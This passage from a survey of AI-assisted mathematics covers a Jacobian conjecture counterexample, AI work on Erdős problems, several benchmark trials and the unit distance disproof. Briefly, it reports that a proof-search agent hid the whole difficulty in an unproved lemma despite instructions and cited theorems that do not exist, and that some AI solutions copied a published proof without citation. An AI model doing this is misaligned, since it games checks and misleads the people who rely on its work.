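| From f₁ | −2 | −48 | −78 | 142 | 444 | 378 | 108 |
| From f₂ | 0 | 48 | 78 | −231 | −666 | −567 | −162 |
| From f₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89 | 222 | 189 | 54 |
| Total | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The parts of the determinant that contain z cancel as well. This short Python program does the full calculation:

```python
from sympy import symbols, Matrix, expand

x, y, z = symbols("x y z")
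u = 1 + x*y
F = Matrix([u**3*z + y**2*u*(4 + 3*x*y),
            y + 3*x*u**2*z + 3*x*y**2*(4 + 3*x*y),
            2*x - 3*x**2*y - x**3*z])
print(expand(F.jacobian([x, y, z]).det()))   # prints -2
```

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day of the announcement, and others did so in Lean. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension.

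### Why the counterexample works

The formulas are easy to check but reveal little about how they were found. In a 2026 post on his blog What's new, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao calculated that for a typical map of degree 7 in three variables, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant would have to vanish. Three polynomials of degree 7 have only 360 coefficients in total, so trying polynomials at random would almost certainly fail.

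Mathematicians found a geometric explanation within days. Multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them can serve as L, so three different pairs give the same product. But if L and Q have no root in common, a small change to the pair moves the roots only slightly, so it remains clear which root belongs to L. Once a condition fixes the scale of L and Q, multiplication therefore sends nearby pairs to different cubics, even though distant pairs can give the same cubic.

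This has the two features that a counterexample needs, but the pairs must also form ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows that the pairs for which a particular coefficient of the cubic equals 1 do so after a polynomial change of variables. He says he has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for this.

Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, used the geometry from this explanation to build new maps that send as many typical points as one likes to the same place. Gao credits Claude Fable 5 with help on the proofs and the writing.

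The two-variable case was still open in November 2026, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026). Liu writes that experts mostly care about this case. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) shows one reason why the three-variable example does not settle it. A polynomial that factorises, such as x(1 + xy), cannot be a component of an invertible map, so it is a natural starting point for a counterexample. A closely related polynomial works in three variables. In two variables, a known theorem states that a map with a constant nonzero determinant is invertible if either component has prime degree. Since x(1 + xy) has degree 3, it cannot be a component of a two-variable counterexample.

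### Failed searches and human guidance

A confirmed construction or counterexample does not show how many searches failed before it was found. Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures." The AlphaEvolve study is more informative than most because it reported on all 67 problems. AlphaEvolve found no counterexample to any of the famous conjectures among them, perhaps because those conjectures are true.

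In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) gave several AI models 113 problems with answers that a program can check. Most of the problems were unsolved. The models found six new results, three each from GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, but most leading models scored under 10%. Low scores are hard to interpret because a problem may have no solution of the required kind. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI expects 10–40% of the problems in its own collection to have no such solution.

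It is also hard for outsiders to tell how much humans guided the work. Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question that led to the Jacobian counterexample. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that mathematically sophisticated people probably steered such projects, and that the prompts have not been published.

An AI system that can find mathematical objects cannot necessarily prove general results about them. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for small Kakeya sets, sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, it found a pattern that seemed to work for infinitely many grid sizes, but they could test only some of them. Gemini Deep Think then proved that the pattern always works, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too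 difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

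## The first Erdős problems: new proofs and rediscovered ones

From October 2025 to the spring of 2026, most AI answers to problems on Bloom's list came from individuals using chatbots that anyone could pay for. Some of the answers were new, but many were already in the literature.

### GPT-5's ten "solutions"

The first episode began as a literature search in October 2025, when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that Problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT about it and got a reference to a published solution (Howlett, 2026, *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*). He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven others.

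Sellke's announcement described the ten problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had only found existing papers he did not know about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the post embarrassing. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Weil deleted it and that OpenAI staff who had repeated the claim apologised. They withdrew the claim that GPT-5 had solved the problems, but the papers it had found were real.

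Bloom also said that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was already impressive. Solutions to minor Erdős problems are hard to find because they often appear in papers that never mention Erdős. Howlett cites Problem 1089, whose answer Google's Gemini found in a passing remark in a 1981 paper.

### Problems 333 and 397

In December 2025, the hobbyist Liam Price and his friend Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They told Quanta Magazine that the model made little progress when it recognized a problem as open, so they wrote prompts that made the problems seem easier. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, which is about sums of sets of integers. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős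 had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto accepted the correction, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked other users to search the literature more carefully.

Problem 397 had an even less obvious source. It concerns the central binomial coefficients C(2n, n), which count the ways to choose n things from 2n. The question is whether a product of some of these numbers can equal a product of others in only finitely many ways, if no number appears twice. The answer is no, because the following equation holds for every whole number a from 2 upwards, with c = 8a² + 8a + 1:

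C(2a, a) × C(4a+4, 2a+2) × C(2c, c) = C(2a+2, a+1) × C(4a, 2a) × C(2c+2, c+1)

For a = 2, it becomes 6 × 924 × C(98, 49) = 20 × 70 × C(100, 50). This is correct because C(100, 50) / C(98, 49) and (6 × 924) / (20 × 70) both equal 3.96.

GPT-5.2 Pro proved the result, and Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, wrote the proof in Lean. But Liu points out that the problem had already appeared in the 2012 exam for choosing China's Olympiad team. Lean verified the proof, but it does not check whether a result is new.

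### Problem 728

Barreto and Price had more success in January with Problem 728, which comes from a 1975 paper by Erdős and three colleagues. The problem is to determine how large a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. For example, a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6 give a + b − n = 2, and 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440.

The wording on Bloom's site was too vague to make clear what Erdős wanted. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, which gives a formal statement of the problem, notes that the version then on the site was trivial. On 4 January 2026, Barreto announced a proof of one version. Users of the site's forum judged it a partial result and agreed that the real question was about gaps roughly proportional to log n. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle that version. The model produced a new argument, and Aristotle completed a Lean proof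 on 6 January.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes #728 as the first Erdős problem that people accepted as fully solved by AI on its own. People chose which version of the problem to prove, but Barreto said nobody had given the AI a mathematical hint, and Tao vouched for this.

The theorem is that for any positive constants C₁ < C₂, there are infinitely many examples with a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, even if a and b must both stay well below n. The proof works as follows:

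1. Let n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the gap is k. The condition then becomes that C(m+k, k) divides C(2m, m).
2. Compare the two numbers one prime at a time. By a theorem of Ernst Kummer, the power of a prime p in C(2m, m) is the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. For m = 3 in base 2, the sum is 11 + 11 = 110, with two carries, and C(6, 3) = 20 is indeed divisible by 2² but not by 2³.
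3. The power of p in C(m+k, k) is no larger than the highest power of p that divides any one of the numbers m+1, m+2, …, m+k. It is therefore enough for m to produce at least that many carries for every prime.
4. Primes above 2k cause no difficulty. If p³ divides one of those k numbers, for instance, then the last three digits of m in base p are all large enough to force a carry.
5. For the smaller primes, choose m at random between a large number M and 2M, with k close to a fixed multiple of log M. On average, at least a third of the digits force a carry, which is usually far more than necessary. The chance of failure for each prime is so small that the total over all primes up to 2k is less than 1. Some choice of m must therefore work for every prime at once.

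The finished proof was Lean code, whereas people usually write a proof in prose and then formalise it. Boris Alexeev, another forum user, ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof. Sothanaphan then worked with ChatGPT to turn the code into a readable paper, checked the paper by hand, and listed where each lemma appears in the Lean file.

A forum user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems credited to AI, looked for an earlier solution to Problem 728 and found none. But the method was not very new. In 2015 the number theorist Carl Pomerance had used Kummer's theorem and the near-random behaviour of digits to study which numbers divide C(2n, n). On 11 January, Pomerance replied to the forum that he could probably adapt his argument to get a similar result. He did so in a short note, *Remarks on the middle binomial coefficient*. The result in its first version was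 slightly stronger than the general theorem that Sothanaphan had extracted from the AI proof.

Even older work had already settled Problem 728 for small C₁ and C₂. Sothanaphan cites published solutions to a problem Erdős set in 1968, which show that the product (m+1)(m+2)…(m+k) divides C(2m, m) for almost all m when k is a small enough multiple of log m. C(m+k, k) always divides that product, so it divides C(2m, m) in these cases too. This argument does not extend to all constants, because for almost all m the product no longer divides C(2m, m) once k exceeds about 0.72 log m.

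AI systems also solved Problems 729 and 401 within days, and people then noticed that modified versions of the same argument solved both. The three new solutions therefore relied largely on one idea, much of which Pomerance had published a decade earlier.

### Problem 1196

In April 2026, Price obtained a solution to Problem 1196 that used a much newer idea. The problem concerns the sum of 1/(a log a) over the members of a primitive set, in which no number divides another. In 1966 Erdős, Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is at least x, the sum can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Jared Lichtman had proved that the primes give the largest sum of any primitive set, about 1.637. He had also proved the best previous bound for the conjecture, with about 1.399 in place of 1.

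GPT-5.4 Pro took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. The proof uses random paths from larger numbers to smaller ones. At each step, the path divides the current number n by one of its prime-power divisors, choosing each power of a prime p with probability log p / log n. From 12, the options are:

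| Divide by | Next number | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | log 2 / log 12 ≈ 28% |
| 4 | 3 | log 2 / log 12 ≈ 28% |
| 3 | 4 | log 3 / log 12 ≈ 44% |

The probabilities add up to 1 because log 12 = log(2 × 2 × 3) = log 2 + log 2 + log 3. Every number on a path divides all the earlier ones, so a path can meet a primitive set at most once.

*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) also explains the argument as a flow through the whole numbers. An amount 1/(n log n) flows out of each number n and is divided among smaller numbers according to the probabilities above. Almost exactly the same amount flows into n from its multiples. The total flow from numbers at or above x to numbers below x is about 1. No part of this flow passes through two members of a primitive set of numbers at or above x, and each member a carries 1/(a log a), so the sum over the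 set exceeds 1 by at most a constant divided by log x.

Much of the earlier work had in effect used a path that always removes the largest prime factor. Alexeev and colleagues say that mathematicians seem to have overlooked the random version since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. Alexeev and colleagues used the random version to settle Problem 1217, another conjecture by the same three mathematicians, and to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes.

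GPT-5.4 Pro found the first proofs of Problems 1196 and 1217 in autonomous runs, but for the theorem about the primes, people supplied the path and suggested two key lemmas. The mathematicians wrote and checked all the final proofs, and Gauss, an AI system from the company Math Inc., formalised a version of the main proof in Lean.

Price, one of the eight authors, chose the problem and ran the model. According to Quanta Magazine, he says he cannot check the proofs he gets from chatbots, so with Barreto's help he found mathematicians who could.

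The solution is much less likely than the earlier ones to have already been in the literature, because Lichtman knew the subject well and had published the best previous bound. Nature (2026) reports that the strategy surprised specialists. Tao told Scientific American that it was "a nice achievement" but that its long-term significance was still unclear. Tao and Lichtman are co-authors of the paper, and Barreto had said he would soon join OpenAI.

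### Tao's register of AI contributions

As such cases accumulated, Tao started a public wiki to record them. It classifies results by how much people contributed and whether comparable work already existed. Jiang and colleagues counted the entries in its final data, which run to 30 June 2026. One problem can have several entries in the same category.

| Category | Problems | Records | What it covers |
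|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | 61 | Little human involvement, with no known comparable work |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | 25 | Little human involvement, but comparable work came to light afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | 38 | Little human involvement, starting from known comparable work |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | 132 | Significant human involvement |
| Literature search | 77 | 84 | AI help in finding earlier work |
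| Formalisation | 184 | 185 | A formal version of a proof or result |
| Rewriting | 9 | 10 | AI help with the exposition |
| Computation | 3 | 3 | AI help with calculations |

The rows overlap, so adding them does not give the total number of problems. They also include partial, incorrect and unverified solutions alongside full ones, so the wiki does not show that AI fully solved 57 problems by itself.

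The first two rows give a rough idea of how often AI rediscovers known mathematics. They contain 86 records in which AI worked with little human help and nobody had identified comparable work beforehand. Someone later found comparable work for 25 of these (29%). The true share may be higher, since searches can miss earlier solutions.

An AI system may also have seen an earlier solution, or something close to it, during training. In January 2026 Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 281, a result Tao called "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* notes that earlier proofs may have influenced the model's answer, although Tao found its proof "rather different" from them.

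### Why the register gives no success rate

The wiki does not record the number of attempts, so a success rate cannot be calculated from it. If all 57 standalone entries were full solutions, the success rate would be 57% for 100 attempts and 0.57% for 10,000. People also choose which problems to try and which answers to post.

To fill this gap, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven created a database of attempts. The Decoder reported that it showed success rates of only 1–2%, with the successes concentrated among easier problems. But according to the database's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, "solved" means only that a model claimed a solution, so counting those labels would not give a success rate either. A reliable rate requires a fixed set of problems and a checked outcome for each one. Google DeepMind's run of Aletheia on 700 problems came closer to this.

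## Trials that report every attempt

### Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. The team could not have read 700 proofs, so Aletheia checked its own answers first and presented 212 as possibly correct. Mathematicians, most of them from other fields, quickly narrowed these down to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined closely. Feng and colleagues report how many answers passed each test:

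| Test | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Clear enough for mathematicians to grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

In 50 cases, Aletheia gave a valid proof of a statement Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Usually it had misread a technical term because nobody had given it the conventions of Bloom's site. In other cases, the problem statement on the site, or Erdős's original, lacked a condition.

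Problem 654 asks whether any n points in the plane, with no four on a circle, must include one that has almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia put half the points on each of two perpendicular lines, in mirror-image pairs, so that every point is equally far from both members of each pair on the other line. No point then has more than about 3n/4 different distances to the others, so the answer is no. But Erdős had elsewhere added the condition that no three points lie on a line, and Aletheia's answer to that version was wrong. The team counted the result as a partial solution.

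Of the 13 meaningful answers, five pointed to solutions already in the literature. Another four were proofs that Aletheia seems to have found independently, but people later discovered earlier proofs. That leaves full solutions to Problems 652 and 1051 and partial solutions to Problems 654 and 1040. The solution to 652 follows immediately from a published theorem.

The paper's revision of 5 February 2026 credits Aletheia with four new solutions. Some reports give five because they rely on an earlier version. The count was once nine, but it fell as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts, and it fell again after publication. Feng and colleagues say that the literature search took more effort than checking the mathematics.

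The 13 answers do not amount to a success rate of 13 in 700. Jiang and colleagues point out that the 13 include solutions found in the literature, and that nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The team also did not grade answers to the 488 problems that Aletheia's own check had ruled out, and some of those answers may have been correct. The four new results make up 0.6% of the 700 problems, or 0.3% without the partial ones.

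### Problem 1051

Feng and colleagues considered Problem 1051 the most interesting of the four, though they called it only "slightly non-trivial". It concerns increasing sequences of whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … that eventually grow at least as fast as c^(2ⁿ) for some c > 1. One example is 4, 16, 256, 65,536, in which each number is the square of the one before. The question is whether the sum

1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

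is always irrational. The answer is yes, and the proof works as follows:

1. Suppose the sum is a fraction. Drop the first few terms if necessary, so that the remaining numbers b₁, b₂, … are all at least 2. The new sum is still a fraction, say p/q. Let Pₙ be the product of the first n numbers, and let Rₙ be the part of the sum from 1/(bₙbₙ₊₁) onwards.
2. Multiplying Rₙ by qPₙ gives a whole number, because Pₙ cancels the denominators of all the earlier terms. This whole number is positive, so Rₙ is at least 1/(qPₙ).
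3. Rₙ is also at most 1.5/bₙ₊₁, so bₙ₊₁ is at most 1.5qPₙ. This limit forces the sequence to grow regularly. There must be a number L > 1 such that bₙ is roughly L^(2ⁿ) and Pₙ is roughly L^(2·2ⁿ).
4. Rₙ is then about as small as its first term, 1/(bₙbₙ₊₁), which is roughly 1/L^(3·2ⁿ). But step 2 says that Rₙ is at least about 1/L^(2·2ⁿ), which is far larger when n is large. This is a contradiction.

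Aletheia's first answer had a weaker step, which relied on "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". Four of the five mathematicians who graded the answer accepted this step, but the fifth thought it too loose, and they never agreed. The team published the proof from another run instead. Barreto later formalised the solution in Lean. Another AI system, described in *LeanMarathon* (2026), used 8,513 lines of code to formalise the research paper that grew out of the solution.

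Feng and colleagues thought that none of the four results deserved its own research paper, and that some were at the level of student exercises.

### A search that only Lean can end

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe a Google DeepMind agent that had to produce proofs in Lean from the start. It works as follows:

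1. The agent receives a Lean file with a formal statement. In place of a proof is the word `sorry`, which tells Lean to accept the gap for now.
2. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes a proof sketch that may contain smaller gaps, also marked `sorry`. Lean reports any errors, and the model revises the sketch.
3. The agent can send a gap to AlphaProof, which may prove the missing claim or show that it is false.
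4. If gaps remain at the end of a working session, the model adds a note about what it learned. Several copies of the model share a pool of sketches, which a cheaper model ranks by how promising they look.
5. The search ends when no gaps remain, or after 3,000 sessions.

The team ran the agent on all 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems then in a public collection called Formal Conjectures. The agent proved 9 of them (2.5%).

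One was Problem 125. Let A be the set of numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and let B be the set that does so in base 4. The question is how common sums of a member of A and a member of B are. Gaps between these sums appear where a power of 3 nearly equals a power of 4, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85. Their sum is 206, so no number from 207 to 242 can be written this way. The agent's proof combines such gaps at many scales to show that the fraction of numbers covered keeps returning to values as close to zero as one likes.

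Adamczewski and Bloom note that the 353 statements include separate parts and variants of the same problem. The nine proofs came from seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved only four of them (26, 125, 152 and 846). It also settled two of the three parts of Problem 12 and a variant of Problem 138, but both problems remain open. Its results on Problem 741 depended on the definition of density.

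The reported cost of a few hundred dollars per problem also excludes most of the work, as Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge, because the agent had to try all 353 statements to find the nine it could solve. They later ran a simpler agent, without AlphaProof or the shared pool, on those nine. It proved them all when given up to 100 attempts at each, although the harder ones cost more. Those proofs therefore did not require AlphaProof or the shared pool, but it is unknown how the simpler agent would have done on the other 344 statements.

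When the agent failed, it often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem, even when it had been instructed not to. In other sketches it relied on "established" theorems that turned out not to exist. A hurried reader could have missed either fault in a prose proof, but in Lean both left a visible `sorry`.

The agent did better on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where it proved 44 of 492 (8.9%). These were probably easier to prove. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), a study that tests language models on the same conjectures, Gemini had selected 500 from a collection of 2,649. It was told to choose interesting conjectures that were good candidates for automated proof and to leave out famous ones. The team then dropped eight for technical reasons.

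### First Proof's unpublished lemmas

First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, tests AI systems on statements that mathematicians have recently proved in their own research but not published. The problems are therefore solvable, and no AI system can have had access to the solutions. On an open problem, an AI system may fail because the problem is too hard for anyone to solve at present.

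In February 2026 the organisers posted ten such problems online and released the proofs a week later. Liu reports that expert reviewers judged an internal OpenAI model to have solved about five of them, and that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's solutions. But there was no formal grading. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* adds that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet and it could be hard to tell how much people had guided the AI.

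For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses built on public models. Each system had 24 hours to solve ten problems, with no human help and no limit on how much text it could generate. Thirty specialists graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. The fortieth solution was missing because of a technical fault.

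Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. For two others, the best solution needed major revisions. On Problem 4, in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress. The count of seven combines the results of four systems, so it may overstate what any one of them could do.

The problems were harder than a random sample of lemmas, because the contributors had first tried them on several other AI models for up to 30 minutes each, and those models solved none of the final ten. The organisers had also dropped two candidates whose answers were too close to published work.

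One system impressed the referees by solving a problem about random processes with a different method from the contributor's. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting the contributor's published proof of a similar result, and several of the solutions copied its terminology and even its labels without citing it. Referees also found that AI systems tended to write out routine steps in detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones.

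Nature concluded that the systems fell short of top mathematicians. But the comparison favours the humans, because the organisers chose only problems their contributors had already solved.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI built its FrontierMath: Open Problems collection partly so that AI's successes could be measured against the number of problems attempted, according to *About FrontierMath*. Mathematicians helped sort the problems into tiers of importance, so that a minor result would not look equal to a major one.

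Even with a fixed list of problems, the score depends on who gets the credit. At first, Epoch AI counted a problem as solved by AI only if the AI had clearly supplied the core ideas. In August 2026 it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix of order 668. The same month it credited humans with settling whether M₂₃, one of the 26 sporadic groups, can be the symmetry group of the roots of a polynomial with rational coefficients. One member of the team that solved the M₂₃ problem said there was no sharp line between the human reasoning and the AI's.

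In September, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for solutions that people directed but would probably not have found without AI. It suggests counting these as AI solutions in analyses with only two categories. A team's solutions could therefore go from being counted as human to being counted as AI, even if the team works the same way as before.

The list also grew to 50 problems in July, and Epoch AI has since removed one because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for a program to check. The website has not shown failed AI attempts since June. The share of problems solved therefore measures what everyone has achieved so far, in an unknown number of attempts, and is not the success rate of any one system.

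### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to avoid unreported failures, undisclosed costs and hidden human guidance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, from 65 problems on his site. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, and included only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

Each AI model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and must prove or disprove it in Lean. The model has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. In the first round, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures (3%). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, resolved none.

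GPT-6 Astra also disproved Problem 1 in that round, but the result did not count. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the test used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. At the true prices, the disproof cost $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the scores to count only solutions that cost $300 or less.

Problem 1 is probably the oldest open problem Erdős left. He posed it in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The first four powers of 2, {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, which has a slightly smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set with n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best previous construction got the fraction down to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra showed that it can be as small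 as one likes, for suitable large n, by building the sets from matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero.

Epoch AI then gave the same model more attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts it resolved five conjectures:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
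| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Most of the other 63 conjectures also received between two and five attempts, and all 172 attempts failed. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

The repeated attempts make it unlikely that the score of two against zero was luck. GPT-6 Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, always for less than $300. A model equally reliable on these two problems would almost certainly have solved at least one in the first round, but none of the other four models did.

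### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table brings together the rates from these trials. For Aletheia, it counts only results that appeared to be new.

| Trial | Attempted | Solved | Rate | Form of proof | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | 700 | 4, two of them partial | 0.6% | Prose | Internal |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, Erdős statements | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | Lean | Public model with internal tools |
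| Tsoukalas and colleagues, integer sequences | 492 | 44 | 8.9% | Lean | Public model with internal tools |
| First Proof, second batch | 10 | 7, by at least one of four systems | 70% | Prose | Public |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 3% | Lean | Pre-release |
| FrontierMath Erdős, four other models | 68 each | 0 | 0% | Lean | Four named models |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all GPT-6 Astra attempts | 68 | 5 | 7% | Lean | Pre-release |

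The choice of problems probably matters most. The Google DeepMind agent and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same success rate on Erdős problems, but they attempted different sets. The agent attempted whatever problems volunteers had formalised, including parts and variants of problems, while GPT-6 Astra attempted a selection of the hardest problems on the site. First Proof's 70% comes from problems with known proofs of at most eight pages, so it does not mean that the systems tested in June were more than twenty times as good as GPT-6 Astra.

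The trials' budgets differ as well. Counting the extra attempts raises GPT-6 Astra's rate on the same conjectures from 3% to 7%. The trials also ran months apart, so a better result in a later trial may reflect a better model, more computing power or easier problems.

Requiring a formal proof can lower or raise the success rate. It can lower the rate because human graders may forgive a small slip that Lean would reject, and because a model that has found a proof can reach its spending limit while formalising it. The unit distance proof, with its 1.2 million lines of Lean, would have had little chance under a $300 limit. Requiring a formal proof can raise the rate because a human reader may reject a proof after finding one step too loose, as happened with Problem 1051, while Lean never rejects a correct formal proof for that reason.

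Solving even a small share of very hard problems can be a large achievement. Mathematicians had studied most of the 68 conjectures for decades, so an expert who spent three days on each would probably solve none. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, one solution costs about $10,000 on average, which Adamczewski and Bloom say may be modest for an important open problem. An attempt on any one conjecture will probably fail, but a company that can afford thousands of attempts could find dozens of solutions even at a 1% success rate.

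One failed attempt also does not show that a problem is beyond AI. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%) by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's October release. The best model had scored 3% two months earlier, but the 17 solutions did not have to meet the benchmark's limits on money, time and number of attempts.

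## Proofs in ordinary prose, checked by mathematicians

In May and August 2026, AI models answered two famous questions in geometry with proofs in ordinary prose. Specialists quickly agreed that the first proof was correct, and then simplified it. The second was so hard to read that a geometer rewrote the whole argument in a different form.

### Counting unit distances

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of n points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

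A finer grid does better because diagonal steps can also have length 1. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, then a step of 3 across and 4 up has length 1, because 3² + 4² = 5². In a 16 × 16 grid, a step of a across and b up fits in (16 − a)(16 − b) places, which makes the pairs easy to count:

| Spacing | Steps of length 1 | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2 × 15 × 16 = 480 |
| 1/5 | (5, 0), (0, 5), and (3, 4), (4, 3) with their mirror images | 2 × 11 × 16 + 4 × 13 × 12 = 976 |
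| 1/√65 | (1, 8), (8, 1), (4, 7), (7, 4) with their mirror images | 4 × 15 × 8 + 4 × 12 × 9 = 912 |

OpenAI illustrated the problem with the third spacing, although the second is better for a grid of this size, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* points out. In a much larger grid, the third spacing is better because a point far from the edge has 16 others at distance 1, compared with 12 for the second.

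The number 65 works well because its prime factors, 5 and 13, split in the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with whole a and b. The factorisations are 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying 2 + i by one of the factors of 13 gives 4 + 7i or 8 − i, which correspond to the steps (4, 7) and (8, −1). Each further prime that splits in this way, such as 17 = (4 + i)(4 − i), doubles the number of steps but also makes them longer, so the grid must grow. With the best balance between the number of steps and the size of the grid, Erdős got n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. The term c/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n.

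Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. He could prove only an upper bound of order n^(3/2), using the fact that two unit circles cross at most twice. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered this to order n^(4/3) in 1984, and nobody has improved the exponent since. Most experts believed the conjecture, partly because mathematicians had proved it for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

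### How the construction beats every grid

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof shows that for infinitely many n, there are n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart, where δ is a fixed positive number. Erdős had used more and more primes in one number system, while the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems.

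These systems are number fields, which extend the fractions by adding roots of polynomials. The degree of a field is how many fractions it takes to specify a member, so the numbers a + bi, where a and b are fractions, form a field of degree 2. In a field of degree 2f, a single prime can split into f pairs of factors, and choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations. Getting that many combinations in the Gaussian integers takes f different primes, so larger and larger primes are needed as f grows.

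Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof, which works as follows:

1. Take a number field of degree 2f in which each member has f complex coordinates. The field must also have the property that a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. The members with a suitable fixed denominator form a grid in a space of 2f real dimensions.
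2. Keep the grid points in a region of fixed radius, and plot only the first coordinate of each one in the plane. This gives at most A^f points, where A is a constant.
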